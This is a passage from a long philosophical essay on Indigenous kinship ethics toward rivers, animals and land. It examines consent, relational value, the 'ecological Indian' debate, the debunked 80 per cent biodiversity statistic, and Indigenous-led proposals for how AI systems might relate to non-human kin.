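Whyte describes a real dispute of this kind over the Mareña Renovables wind farm in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, which was to be the largest in Latin America and to prevent 879,000 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Some Indigenous residents resisted it because they feared the desecration of their land, faced threats when they raised concerns and had no chance of respectful consultation. The project ended in 2018. Whyte argues that planners go wrong when they first work out how to cut emissions and only then ask whether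 they can do so with consent. According to one scholar he quotes, Indigenous farmers in the region didn't object to wind power itself, but wanted a share of the benefits and a collective say, so a different process might have led to a similar wind farm. But emissions also harm people who never consented to them. Whyte answers that repairing relationships is itself urgent, but this doesn't settle what to do if the repair takes too long to prevent serious climate harm.

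Whyte thinks consent also matters in dealings with non-human beings, though it is not obvious how a river could give it. Kimmerer's essay "The Honorable Harvest" offers a workable answer for plants. Morton-Wilcox, in *Values of the Land*, finds care, consent, respect and reciprocity at the centre of the essay. Kimmerer asks a patch of plants for permission, checks whether it is large and healthy enough to spare any, and leaves it alone if it isn't. An ecologist could do most of this without asking permission, but a harvester who asks arrives prepared to take nothing.

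The sums also leave out what happens after the water has moved. For B's people, accepting water from A would create a debt, which they might acknowledge with ceremonies, gifts or help in a bad year. They might also not want the water. Māori groups have objected to mixing the waters of different rivers because each has its own mauri, or life force, so they might see the "+1" for river B as a harm.

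A modeller could subtract 5 points for acting without consent and a few more for omitting a ceremony. That can reproduce any single verdict, but the modeller has to know the verdict before choosing the numbers. The penalty can also be outweighed, so under this scoring it would be right to override A's people if this stopped engineers elsewhere from overriding two other groups. Trying to teach an AI system about kinship by giving certain rivers extra weight would have the same problems.

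The impersonal sum represents only those Western thinkers who hold that nature's value lies in states of affairs and that our duty is to maximise it. Like A's descendants, Taylor would probably reject the diversion, because it harms and interferes with the creatures living in A, and his theory includes no general duty to improve life for those in B and C. But his reasons would differ from theirs, since his rule applies equally to everybody, including B's descendants, and an agreement between the two peoples wouldn't change what anyone owes the fish. O'Neill also rejects adding up goods.

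### Does kinship need intrinsic value underneath it?

A defender of intrinsic value might say that kinship only adds to a duty that already exists. People owe their mothers special care, but their mothers would matter anyway. People owe nothing to a clock, even if it has been in the family for generations. On this view, descent from a river creates no duty to it unless the river already matters for its own sake.

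A thing can come to matter for its own sake through a relationship. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) argues that some things are valuable for their own sake, but not because of their internal nature. A common example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People prize it for itself, but only because of what he did with it. A river might similarly matter for its own sake because of what it has been to its people.

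The kinship account says that people can wrong a river, but nobody wrongs a pen by snapping it. Kramm reports a view of the philosopher Joseph Raz that makes this problem worse. Raz thought a companion dog gets its value from its relationship with its owner, and that only the owner's well-being has ultimate value. If the same is true of a river, the supposed duty to the river is really a duty to the people who love it.

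Defenders of kinship can answer in two ways. Miller would insist that mutual dependence is enough for people to owe things to a river, which a sentientist will deny. Defenders could instead concede that living things and ecosystems have some moral standing of their own, and say that kinship determines who owes them what. The concession seems the better choice because it preserves the distinctive parts of the account. Kinship would then also help to close the gap O'Neill identifies between a thing having a good and anyone having a duty to promote it. This still won't persuade a committed sentientist. However, most people believe they have some duties to dead relatives, who no longer experience anything, so the idea of owing something to a relative without sentience is less unusual than it sounds.

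### Rivers without relatives

Partiality is probably the most serious objection in practice. If duties follow relationships, a river may have nobody to defend it because it never had relatives, or because a government drove them away. Kramm reports that in 2022 a Dutch minister rejected rights for the Wadden Sea partly because the Netherlands has no Indigenous people whose relationship to the territory would justify such rights. Kramm answers that Spain has granted rights to the Mar Menor, a coastal lagoon, without relying on any Indigenous philosophy.

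Kinship does give strangers some duties. O'Loughlin's rule against exploitation applies to everyone, and she adds that living well includes protecting others' relationships. She compares this to knowing which nights your neighbours' grandchildren sleep over before you plan a loud party. Whyte extends kinship to diplomacy between societies. Askew (2025), in *Re-Learning Reciprocity*, considers whether early treaties with Indigenous nations in Canada gave settlers legal obligations to those nations' more-than-human relatives. If so, a settler could have a duty to a river because of a treaty promise, without any claim of descent.

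These replies work for places where people live, or where someone can still say what the relationship requires, but they work badly for a deep-sea vent or an uninhabited island. Rolston and Taylor have a much more direct reason to object to destroying those. Someone could accept both accounts and so have a general duty not to wreck any river and further duties to a few particular rivers, just as most people think they have a duty not to harm any child and further duties to their own children.

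### If the ancestry isn't literally true

Human kinship doesn't depend on biology, and adopted children have the same claims on their families as other children. In the Whanganui statute, New Zealand's Parliament defined descent among the river's people to include legal adoption and Māori customary adoption as well as birth. If custom can make a child part of a genealogy, it could perhaps do the same for a river. So duties to a river as an ancestor don't necessarily lapse because it is nobody's biological ancestor. Whyte and Miller don't treat descent as essential in any case.

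Patty Krawec, an Anishinaabe writer whom O'Loughlin quotes, defends the literal claim instead. She says it is a scientific statement that the land is her ancestor, because minerals from the ground become part of whoever eats the food grown there. The chemistry is right, but the same reasoning would make land in Spain an ancestor of a Londoner who eats Spanish tomatoes.

Setting biology aside preserves the duty to a relative, but not every belief that goes with it. Whyte quotes Larry Merculieff, an Unangan writer from Alaska, who says that if hunters fail to honour an animal that has given itself to them, its spirit will not take physical form again, and there will be one fewer seal or bear for ever. This is a claim about causes, and a hunter who stopped believing it would lose one reason for honouring the seal, though he could still have others, such as gratitude. Deloria, who believed literally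 that the universe is alive, would presumably not have welcomed a defence that gives up so much.

### If everything is a relative

O'Loughlin counts a thing as a member of the moral community if it stands in relation to anything else, and everything does. The Métis scholar Zoe Todd extends kinship even to oil, as part of the landscape of her homeland. If everything is kin, calling something kin seems to rule nothing out. Miller's test may also be too broad, because a full description of someone with a chronic viral infection has to mention the virus, and it would be strange to call the virus family.

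The reply is that kinship alone was never meant to determine how to act. Each relationship has its own requirements, and people may defend themselves against a violent uncle without denying that he is their uncle. Miller takes four values from the historian Brenda Macdougall's account of Métis families: reciprocity, mutual support, decency and order. He suggests that an act is impermissible if it would be indecent within a given relationship, and that people can judge decency by asking what would let the relationship run smoothly.

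This is a good answer where people have worked out the requirements over generations. A rāhui on a shellfish bed, for example, leaves little doubt about what is forbidden. Elsewhere the account gives much less guidance. O'Loughlin advises people to work together to pay attention to their relations, invest in them and stop exploiting them, which is sensible but wouldn't decide a dispute about a dam. The objection therefore succeeds against "we are all related" as a general principle, but is much weaker against a particular people's customs for a particular river.

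### Relational values

In *Why protect nature?*, the conservation researchers Chan and colleagues (2016) tried to account for reasons like these by proposing "relational values" as a third class alongside instrumental and intrinsic values. *An examination of how six reasons for valuing nature are endorsed* quotes their definition of these values as preferences, principles and virtues about relationships between people and nature. Chan and colleagues add that the values are "not present in things but derivative of relationships and responsibilities to them". For example, an angler might return every year to the stretch of river where his father taught him to fish. He could catch fish elsewhere, so the river is more than a means to him, but he isn't thinking about the value it would have in a world without people.

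There is some evidence that people think about relational values as a distinct category. *Relational values resonate broadly and differently than intrinsic or instrumental values* (Klain, Olmsted and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 400 residents of the north-eastern United States, 253 Costa Rican farmers and 260 tourists in Costa Rica. Their answers to statements about relational values formed a pattern distinct from their answers to the New Ecological Paradigm, an established questionnaire on environmental attitudes. However, a survey can't show that there is a third kind of value, and *Why nature matters*, a systematic review, describes fuzzy boundaries and overlapping meanings among intrinsic, instrumental and relational values. O'Neill's distinctions explain much of the overlap. Relational value excludes intrinsic value in Moore's sense, but it is compatible with valuing something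 as an end, as the angler may value the river.

*Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings* criticises appeals to things like a sense of place because they still tie nature's value to what humans value. This criticism seems fair for relational values as survey researchers measure them, by whether people agree with certain statements. But a kinship duty is supposed to bind even a descendant who disagrees with those statements. The category of relational values also groups the angler's attachment to the river with the duty of the river's descendants, as two values that a planner can compare. This is better than ignoring both, but it leaves out the possibility that the descendants, unlike the angler, have a right to be asked.

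The Whanganui statute uses the older language of intrinsic value for relational ideas. Section 13 calls the river's four values "the intrinsic values that represent the essence of Te Awa Tupua". One of them is the connection that the iwi and hapū have with the river, along with their responsibility to it. In Moore's sense of "intrinsic" this would be a contradiction, because a responsibility is a relation. The word probably means something closer to "essential" here. On a relational ontology, the river's ties to its people are part of what the river is, so they count among its intrinsic values.

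The Whanganui statute's wording could still mislead officials. The Resource Management Act also required them to have particular regard to the "intrinsic values of ecosystems", which it defined as including biological diversity and the characteristics that keep an ecosystem functioning. An official who read the Whanganui statute the same way would consult an ecologist and might not think to ask the hapū.

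## Have Indigenous peoples lived by these ideas, and does the argument depend on it?

The "ecological Indian" is the stereotype of Native Americans as people who live in harmony with nature, take only what they need and use everything they take. Similar stereotypes exist of Indigenous peoples elsewhere. The stereotype matters here because many outsiders are drawn to kinship ethics by its supposed results. They believe that people who regarded animals and rivers as relatives took good care of them, and that others would do the same if they adopted this outlook. Anthropologists, ecologists and Native writers have argued about the first belief for more than three decades.

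### A speech and an advertisement

Europeans idealised the peoples of the Americas long before ecology became a concern. In *The Ecologically Noble Savage* (Cultural Survival, 1991), the conservation biologist Kent Redford quotes early chroniclers who thought that Indians lived in a golden age, in open gardens, without laws or judges. In his view, twentieth-century conservationists revived this picture when they wrote that Indigenous people lived in balance with their environment.

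The most famous text in this tradition is a speech that Chief Seattle, a leader on Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast, supposedly gave in December 1854. *Thus Spoke Chief Seattle* (Clark, 1985) calls the speech undocumented. Henry Smith published the first version in a Seattle newspaper in October 1887, almost 33 years later. Nobody has found the notes he said he used, and government records of the 1850s don't mention the speech. The environmental passages, including the line that the earth does not belong to man, come from *Chief Seattle's Speech* (Perry, 1972), a script written for a film by the Southern Baptist Radio and Television Commission. In the script, Seattle remembers buffalo that white men shot from a passing train, but the real Seattle lived far from the great herds and died before a railway crossed the continent.

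The "Crying Indian" advertisement, which first aired on Earth Day in 1971, shows a Native man shedding a tear over litter and pollution. The actor, Iron Eyes Cody, was Italian American (ABC 17 News). CBS News (2023) reported that many Native Americans found the advertisement a painful reminder of the stereotypes they face. In February 2023, Keep America Beautiful, the non-profit behind the advertisement, retired it and transferred the rights to the National Congress of American Indians.

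Perry and the advertisers attributed a 1970s message to an Indian from the past, so neither work is evidence of what any Native people believed. There is better evidence, such as Hallowell's fieldwork with the Ojibwe, and the invented message does not weaken it.

Philosophers have contributed to the stereotype too. Waller (1996), in *When Environmentalists Dehumanize American Indians*, quotes an essay in which Callicott credits "savage" people with something like an intuitive grasp of ecological relationships. Callicott means this as praise, but the description makes knowledge that people worked out and taught to their children sound like an instinct.

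### Redford's three conditions

Redford agreed that Indigenous people know a great deal about their surroundings, and that some of their methods of growing crops together, improving soil and harvesting forest plants are better than their neighbours'. But he objected to the idea that they would use these methods in all circumstances. Researchers were coming to believe that people had severely altered most tropical forests before Europeans arrived. Indian hunters throughout the American tropics had since taken up firearms, often with flashlights and outboard motors. In 1989 Guajajara people in Brazil took prisoners to force the government's Indian agency to let them sell timber from their land. Redford didn't blame them, and asked why they shouldn't have the same right to sell timber as a logging company.

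According to Redford, the traditional methods that researchers had documented are sustainable only where population density is low, land is abundant and people have little to do with markets. The Irapa-Yukpa of western Venezuela, for example, once moved over a large area in search of game and plants. After they settled to grow coffee and work for wages, their hunters eliminated most of the large animals near the villages, and families spent much of their cash on canned meat and fish.

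If Redford is right, outsiders who adopt a people's outlook but don't live under the same conditions can't expect the same results. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make a modern economy sustainable by teaching people to see rivers as relatives.

### Krech on bison, beaver and fire

The anthropologist Shepard Krech III made the best-known case against the stereotype in his 1999 book, *The Ecological Indian*. He defined an ecologist as someone who thinks systematically about the environment and its connected parts, and a conservationist as someone who avoids waste and deliberately leaves animals and other resources usable for later generations. He then searched the historical record for people who met these definitions, and often didn't find them.

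Krech's most vivid evidence concerns bison. *Buffalo Tales*, his essay for teachers, describes how hunters on the Great Plains lured a herd toward a cliff and drove it over the edge. Observers reported drives that killed from 30 to 1,000 animals. Fifty cows alone yielded 11,000 to 20,000 pounds of usable meat, so it is not surprising that hunters sometimes took only the best parts or left animals untouched. They did so partly for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of stopping a drive halfway.

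Other reasons came from the hunters' relationship with the bison, and these are more troubling for defenders of kinship ethics. Plains peoples regarded bison as other-than-human persons and kin, and prayed to them before killing them. But hunters sometimes tracked down every animal that escaped a drive, however many had already died, because they believed survivors would warn other bison. Some also believed the herds spent part of the year on grasslands at the bottom of lakes. If few bison came back one year, those hunters could assume the rest were still in the lakes, and had no reason to think they were killing too many.

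Krech argued that the Algonquian peoples of northern Canada learned to conserve beaver mainly from Europeans. The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs across the region, tried to rebuild beaver numbers after 1821 and encouraged families to keep separate hunting territories. When he wrote about fire, Krech concentrated on large prairie fires and wrote less about the small, controlled burns people used in California and on the Northwest Coast.

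### The replies

Vine Deloria Jr., whose defence of a living universe appeared earlier, found Krech's evidence thin. Amerinda's *Vine Deloria Jr.s' Reaction to Sheppard Kroch's Book The Ecological Indian* summarises his review. One of Krech's examples is a site in Colorado where hunters drove almost 200 bison into a gully some 8,000 years ago. Deloria answered that 200 animals out of perhaps 30 million is not excessive, and that a single hunt so long ago is no basis for judging the hunters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also suggested that scholars attack the image of the good Indian because real Indians disappointed their Boy Scout fantasies, but their motives don't bear on whether Krech was right.

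Other critics thought Krech blamed the wrong people for the near-extinction of the bison. The Nation's *The First Environmentalists* complains that his 26-page bison chapter gives three pages to white hunters and omits the US Army. Yet the Seneca scholar Mohawk (2001), in *Review of The Ecological Indian*, notes that Krech admits there is no evidence that Indian hunting was reducing the herds. In his essay for teachers, Krech attributes the collapse mostly to the growing market for hides and tongues, in a setting of drought, disease, cattle and railroads. The waste at the cliffs is therefore largely separate from the disappearance of the bison, and it is much better evidence of what hunters valued.

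Mohawk's main objection is that Krech could search hundreds of cultures and several centuries for bad behaviour, and was bound to find some. He also thinks Krech paid too little attention to the difference between traditional cultures and those that trade had already changed. Tucson Weekly gives an example of such a change from the book. When Plains families began to move their belongings with horses instead of dogs, they built larger tipis, which took 12 to 20 bison hides instead of six or seven. Still, Krech's stated target was a claim about all Native Americans, and one good counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

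The anthropologist Harvey Feit (2007), in *Myths of the Ecological Whitemen*, agrees that it is a myth that Native Americans were universally conservationists, but rejects the account that fur companies taught them to conserve beaver. One company policy was to refuse the pelts of very young animals, or pay less for them. The policy could work only if trappers already knew how to avoid catching young beavers. Cree hunters told Feit that they set traps far from the lodge, where the young rarely go, and release small beavers that they catch by hand. Missionaries and traders had described Algonquians catching beavers by hand since the seventeenth century.

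Feit also says it isn't clear what trappers could have learned about conservation from the company. Where it had rivals, it encouraged trappers to take as many beavers as possible, and sometimes supplied the equipment, so that competitors would find nothing left to buy. Feit makes a good case that Krech gave Europeans too much credit for teaching conservation. His argument does less to weaken Krech's other claim, that Algonquian hunters had repeatedly depleted beaver in some places.

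### Whose idea of conservation?

All of this assumes that conservation is the right thing to look for, which the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy disputed in a 2005 article in *Ethnohistory*. Nadasdy argued that scholars had examined their assumptions about what makes someone Indigenous, but not about conservation and environmentalism. He said those ideas come from Europe and North America, so using them to describe Indigenous people's values already puts those values into foreign terms. In *Returning to Fields*, the Dakota writer Kevin Lee López made a similar complaint about Redford.

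Many northern Indigenous hunters believe that an animal gives itself to the person who catches it. To them, an angler who catches a trout and puts it back is playing with a fish that offered itself as food, though he may consider himself a conservationist. A biologist who counts fish would prefer catch-and-release to keeping the trout, but a hunter who judges how people treat fish would not.

In *The gift in the animal*, Nadasdy (2007) argues that anthropologists usually treat hunters' accounts of exchange with animals as symbolic, and that this makes it easier for officials to dismiss the possibility that hunters' knowledge could be a factual basis for wildlife policy.

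Nadasdy's argument is a good defense of Plains hunters' character. If they had no rule against leaving meat behind, they weren't hypocrites for doing so. But the argument is a weaker reason to ignore outcomes, because people who depend on bison will go hungry without them, whatever concepts they use. Many of the traditions also include warnings about scarcity. Ojibwe hunters, for example, feared that the masters of the animals would withhold game.

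Eric Alden Smith and Mark Wishnie proposed a more careful test in a 2000 review of research on small-scale societies. A practice counts as conservation only if it prevents or reduces depletion or damage and people designed it to do so. If 50 people hunt a huge forest with bows and the deer remain plentiful, their hunting is sustainable, but it is not conservation, because they might have killed every deer if they could. The rāhui at Pukerua Bay passes the test if it works, since people closed the fishery to let it recover. Smith and Wishnie concluded that deliberate conservation is rare in small-scale societies, but sustainable use is widespread and often preserves biodiversity as a side effect.

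Smith and Wishnie's "design" requirement is a demanding standard for a kinship duty. A hunter who spares a pregnant animal out of respect may help the population without intending to. His restraint fails their test, but it is still relevant to whether respect protects animals.

### The moa

New Zealand has one of the clearest cases of depletion. When Polynesian settlers arrived, around the end of the thirteenth century, the islands had nine species of moa, flightless birds the largest of which weighed more than 200 kilograms. All nine were extinct within a century or two. In a 2000 paper in *Science*, Richard Holdaway and Chris Jacomb modelled the decline and found that a small founding population could have hunted the birds to extinction in roughly a hundred years, because moa bred slowly. Later studies of ancient DNA found no sign that the birds had been declining before people came.

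The settlers were few, had plenty of land and sold nothing to outside markets, so they met all three of Redford's conditions, but the extinction still happened. Their descendants developed the practice now called kaitiakitanga, so people sometimes use the extinction to dismiss that practice.

Māori sayings preserve the memory of the moa. One is *ka ngaro i te ngaro a te moa*, "lost as the moa is lost". Priscilla Wehi and colleagues analysed the language of such sayings in a 2018 article and concluded that the loss was important in shaping Māori ecological thought. It is plausible that customs like rāhui owe something to it, but this is difficult to establish because nobody knows when people first closed a shellfish bed. Mohawk describes a similar tradition among the Hopi, who tell of past worlds whose peoples exploited nature and so destroyed themselves.

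A community that tells stories like these is not claiming that its ancestors always behaved well. If people learned restraint by failing at it, evidence of those failures is part of the norm's history and can't refute the norm.

### Forests under Indigenous control

Evidence from the present is more favourable, but Indigenous lands are often remote, and remote forests tend to survive no matter who owns them. To account for this, researchers match each patch of forest on Indigenous land with a patch elsewhere that has a similar slope, climate and distance from roads, then compare how much of each has gone after several years. Jocelyne Sze and colleagues did this across the tropics in a 2022 study and found about a fifth less deforestation on Indigenous lands than on comparable land without protection.

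Allen Blackman and colleagues (2017) used satellite images to follow communities in the Peruvian Amazon before and after they received legal title to their land. Forest clearing fell by more than three-quarters over the year they received title and the year after. A community's beliefs about the forest presumably don't change much in two years, but its legal position had changed, and perhaps officials and loggers paid closer attention to the boundary. Kinship may still be one reason communities use their title to keep the forest standing, but the study can't show this.

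Reviews of many studies have the same limitation. Neil Dawson and colleagues (2021) examined 169 publications on conservation projects. They found good results for both nature and human well-being in 56 per cent of cases under local control, compared with 16 per cent of cases under outside control. They included both Indigenous and non-Indigenous local communities, and counted successes without measuring their size. Overall, this research supports giving Indigenous peoples secure control of their lands much more clearly than it supports adopting their ethics elsewhere.

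### The 80 per cent claim

Advocates have often relied on a much larger figure, that Indigenous territories contain 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity. UN agencies, charities, scientists and some Indigenous leaders repeated it for about 20 years. In a 2024 comment in *Nature*, *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples it is meant to support*, Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues traced the claim and rejected it. Three of the thirteen authors identify as Indigenous.

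A search of two academic literature databases found 348 documents that included the claim, 186 of them peer-reviewed articles. None was older than 2002, when a UN commission said in a report that Indigenous peoples "nurture" 80 per cent of biodiversity. A 2008 World Bank report seems to have done most to spread the figure. It cited a 2005 World Resources Institute publication. The closest statement in that publication is that seven Indigenous communities in the Philippines had kept over 80 per cent of their original high-biodiversity forest cover.

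The earliest possible source they found was a 2001 encyclopedia chapter, which said that Indigenous peoples live in nearly 80 per cent of the world's 136 land ecoregions, large areas with distinctive plants and animals. By 2009, in a UN food agency report that cited the chapter, this had become 80 per cent of the remaining biodiversity. These claims are very different, because peoples can live in most ecoregions without looking after most of the plants and animals there.

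The number could not have been right in any case, because biodiversity includes variation within species, between species and among ecosystems, and nobody has a unit for adding these together. Even a count of species alone would fail, because scientists have yet to describe millions of them. Only two of the documents in the search questioned the claim, and a fact-checking service had confirmed it.

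Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues replace it with several smaller claims. In 2018 Indigenous peoples managed or had tenure over more than a quarter of the earth's land surface, including at least 37 per cent of the remaining natural land. Their lands include more than a third of the world's intact forest landscapes. About 60 per cent of the land mammals with reliable habitat data have more than a tenth of their range there. These figures show where nature and Indigenous land overlap, but not why. Comparisons of Indigenous lands with protected areas matched for habitat and location are more informative. In these comparisons, the Indigenous lands have at least as many species and fewer alien ones, and have kept a similar share of their habitat.

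Garnett and Fernández-Llamazares (2024), in *For decades, we've been told 80% of the world's biodiversity is found on Indigenous lands*, explained the correction to general readers. Alex Shankland, a researcher who has worked on territorial rights in Brazil, accepted the research but objected to how *Nature* presented it. In *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity* (2024), he found it very unhelpful that the headline said there was "no basis" for the claim. Readers who see only a headline could easily conclude that Indigenous lands don't matter much. But the false number was also a risk, because people who defend Indigenous land with a calculation may lose the land when somebody refutes the calculation. Redford had given a similar warning about a different argument in 1991.

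### Three questions that the debate runs together

Krech and his critics often move between three questions: whether a people had a norm of treating other beings as kin, whether they followed it, and whether it is a good norm. The evidence for each is different.

Plains hunters clearly had norms about bison, since they prayed to the animals and blamed failed hunts on mistakes in the ritual. Whether they followed those norms depends on what the norms required. Tracking down the survivors of a drive would break a rule against killing more than you need. But nothing in Krech's account suggests that these hunters had such a rule, so they may have met all their obligations to the bison and still wasted meat. The difficulty therefore belongs under the third question. A duty of respect did not protect the herds when the people who had it also believed that bison were safe at the bottom of a lake.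 The belief seems more at fault than the duty, and people can keep the duty without the belief, honouring the animals while also counting them. Krech reports in *Indian Country Today* that several tribes have tried to stop people killing bison that wander out of Yellowstone National Park and to put the animals in the care of an intertribal cooperative.

Which answers matter depends on why someone wants to draw on kinship ethics. The most popular argument, and the weakest, is that these peoples protected nature, so everyone should think as they did. It requires a yes to the first two questions, and also evidence that following the norm protected the forest. An AI developer who wrote kinship into a model's principles because of the 80 per cent figure would have no good reason left without that figure.

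A philosopher such as Miller, who thinks that people owe things to the beings they depend on, needs only the third question to be answered yes. People often break promises, but that doesn't mean promises aren't binding. History still matters somewhat, because a norm that no community has ever lived by would probably be unworkable. A few working examples, such as a shellfish closure that people respected, are enough to answer that worry.

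Claims to authority depend least on how a people's ancestors treated nature. When Ngāti Te Ata asked for a say over the Manukau Harbour, it mattered that they recognised a duty to the harbour and had an ongoing relationship with it. How their distant ancestors treated the moa did not matter. Governments don't normally check whether a farmer's ancestors overhunted before recognising his title. Feit criticises Krech for tying present rights to past conduct, because Krech ended his discussion of the fur trade with conclusions about what rights Native Americans can have today.

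### Tribes that choose coal

The stereotype does the most damage when Indigenous people want something other than conservation. In the 1960s the Navajo and Hopi tribal councils agreed to let the Peabody Coal Company strip-mine their lands, and the coal later generated about 2 per cent of US electricity. The mining scarred the land badly, and people in both tribes disagreed about it. According to Thornber (2013), coal and uranium sustained the Navajo economy for decades, and the Navajo did not ban uranium mining on their lands until 2005. Some Hopi defended the coal mine by saying that their tradition teaches people how to use the gifts of Mother Earth.

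Outsiders have treated such choices as grounds for taking rights away. When the Miccosukee of Florida proposed to build 65 houses in Everglades National Park, environmentalists whispered that they were poor stewards who didn't deserve special rights as Indians. Rights that depend on good stewardship are insecure from the start. Redford describes how Colombia gave Indians more than half of its rainforest on the theory that they would protect it, but kept the minerals and commercial extraction rights for the state. Grande, in *Beyond the Ecologically Noble Savage*, observes that environmentalists have both used and refuted the stereotype, and argues for the authority of Native peoples themselves.

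Some members of a community that accepts a mine or a waste dump may still think it violates their kinship with the land, and they may be right. In 1995 the Mescalero Apache of New Mexico voted against storing nuclear waste on their reservation, partly because many regarded the land as sacred. Within two months they voted again and approved it. They had high unemployment and a housing shortage, and the project offered as much as $1 billion over 40 years. People who controlled jobs and housing had also reportedly lobbied hard for it, so there are reasons to doubt how free the second vote was. But an AI system trained on the stereotype would probably treat the first vote as the authentically Apache one without looking at how either vote was conducted.

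## What do Indigenous-led projects propose for AI?

Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers who work on AI have made two proposals that are easy to confuse. One is that AI systems should respect the rivers, animals and other beings that people already count as relatives. The other is that AI systems are, or could become, relatives themselves. A person can accept either without the other. Both appear in *Making Kin with the Machines*, a 2018 essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite that draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought.

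### Against human flourishing as the only goal

Lewis and colleagues were replying to a manifesto by Joi Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab. Ito had criticised people who think computers will eventually simulate and solve everything, and had written that everything is interconnected. They agreed with that, but objected that Ito still treated human flourishing as the goal, for instance when he praised the engineers' association IEEE for developing AI guidelines around human well-being. They proposed a "circle of relationships" that would also include non-human kin, from background programs and robot dogs to future AI systems.

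Ito could answer that human well-being already covers rivers and forests, because people can't live well without them. Usually the two goals would lead to the same choices. But when people stand to gain more than they lose from ruining a river, a designer who aims only at human flourishing has no reason to object.

Arista, a historian who wrote the Hawaiian part, accepts the idea of flourishing. She says Hawaiians have long judged conduct by it, under the name pono, which means something like correct and in balance. But people can assess pono only by looking at the health of the land and its people together, so humans could not achieve it alone. She calls AI ʻĀIna, a pun on ʻāina, the word for land, and she suggests treating AI as Hawaiians treat whatever feeds them, such as Hāloa, the taro. At present, she writes, people imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to the wealth and mana of its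 developers. She thinks this one-sided arrangement also upsets relations among humans and threatens the earth. Much of her complaint is about who benefits from AI, and a reader can share it without regarding AI as kin.

Kite, a Lakota artist, asks what can be a relative. In Lakota thought, animals, stones and weather can have an inner life, and spirits come from a power outside humans, who cannot create them. Kite therefore asks whether a machine already contains a spirit that no engineer put there, rather than the usual question of when engineers will have made a mind. She leaves this open, and says she isn't arguing about which entities qualify. She warns that if a society may treat even one kind of object as beneath any relationship, no being is safe from enslavement. Indigenous people have reason to take this seriously, since scientists and preachers once declared them non-human. As a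 general claim it is too strong, because many people have no regard for tools such as hammers and never enslave anyone.

Kite also describes the huŋká ceremony, by which Lakota people make one another relatives. Anyone who wants to become huŋká has to provide a feast and presents, and should consider beforehand whether they can. The ceremony is for humans, but she takes its emphasis on reciprocity as a model for relations with all beings. On this model, becoming kin requires giving something, so calling a chatbot a relative would not be enough to make it one.

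### Pechawis's dinner guests

Pechawis wrote the Cree part, which starts from wahkohtowin, the idea of kinship that the philosopher John Miller also builds on. In early 2018 he and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native friends from several nations, and he suggested accepting AIs into the circle of kinship. Most of the guests opposed this, some so vehemently that it surprised him. One later explained by email that people had already advanced AI as "exploitative, capitalist technology", which was a bad sign for making it kin.

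Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper whose advice Pechawis relied on, reacted quite differently. When Pechawis asked whether Cree people would accept AIs as kin, Goulet immediately began listing the kinship terms they would use: nisîmis for a younger brother or sister, nimis for an older sister, and others for uncles and aunts. Pechawis then asked whether Goulet would accept one himself. After some thought, he said "yes, but with a proviso". He explained that he would treat a baby giraffe and his baby grandchild differently, as most people would. He also suggested that many Cree people would flatly refuse.

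Pechawis takes this to mean that acceptance depends partly on how human, or how natural, a being seems. The proviso could also mean that an AI can be a relative and still have a much weaker claim on Goulet than his grandchild does.

Pechawis calls his guests' doubts valid, but still believes that these machines are kin in the Cree understanding. He fears anonymous AIs that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples, but he isn't worried about a rogue superintelligence. As one remedy, he considers having Indigenous people build AI themselves, including the programming languages. But they make up about 5 per cent of Canada's population and 2 per cent of that of the United States, so they would produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. He therefore also imagines befriending self-aware AIs that are curious about people, teaching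 them Cree ways through the language and perhaps inviting some to ceremonies. This fits poorly with his fear, because a corporation that controls an AI would presumably also control what the AI could learn from a Cree host.

### Two workshops on Oʻahu

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), by the working group of the same name, grew out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. "Protocol" here means the customary rules for properly starting and maintaining a relationship. The organisers also liked the word's meaning in computing, where protocols let machines exchange data. They wanted developers to see that when they build a product, they are also building a relationship.

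Thirty-five people accepted invitations to the first workshop, on 1 and 2 March. They included engineers, artists, scientists and language keepers from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, and most were Indigenous. After an opening ceremony, small groups imagined their communities 50 to 100 years ahead and described an object through which people would interact with AI. The participants reduced their ideas to five themes. One was AI as skabe, from an Anishinaabe word for the respected helper at a ceremony. They offered this as an alternative to AI as slave or tyrant. Many worried that outsiders would misuse what they shared, so the group kept the recordings for internal use and agreed that everyone would review the paper before publication. Thirteen people took part in the second workshop, an eight-day residency that began on 26 May, and drafted most of the paper there.

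### Seven guidelines

The paper's seven guidelines are not ranked by importance. The last column of the table below applies each one to an invented company building an AI system to advise farmers on irrigation.

| Guideline | What it asks of a designer | In the irrigation case |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | Design with a specific community, and connect its needs to wider ones | Work with the people of this river, not from a general idea of Indigenous values |
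| Relationality and reciprocity | Make the system represent how humans and non-humans depend on each other; let communities decide the system's own place among their relations | Show what pumping does to eels as well as to crops |
| Responsibility, relevance and accountability | Give the community useful support and answer to it first | Take complaints from the river's people before requests from investors |
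| Governance from Indigenous protocols | Base rules for the use, role and rights of AI on customary rules | Find out who may speak for the river |
| The cultural nature of computing | Notice your own assumptions and make room for others | Question whether water left in the river is "unused" |
| Ethical design of the extended stack | Judge everything from mining and energy to disposal, and do no harm | Count the metals in the sensors and the power for the servers |
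| Data sovereignty | Let communities control the collection, analysis and use of their data | Ask before mapping places where people catch eels |

The guidelines are much more useful to a designer for deciding whom to ask than for settling a disagreement. If the farmers and the eels need water in the same month, the list gives no way to decide how much each should get. "Do no harm" is also impossible to follow literally, since every mine harms something. The authors labelled the list "v.1" and expected communities to change it.

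They also warned that the paper is no substitute for relationships of mutual care with specific communities. They hoped communities would use the guidelines to write their own, and that outsiders would use them to start a conversation. A developer who copied all seven guidelines into a model's instructions without speaking to anyone would break the first one.

### An app and an eel

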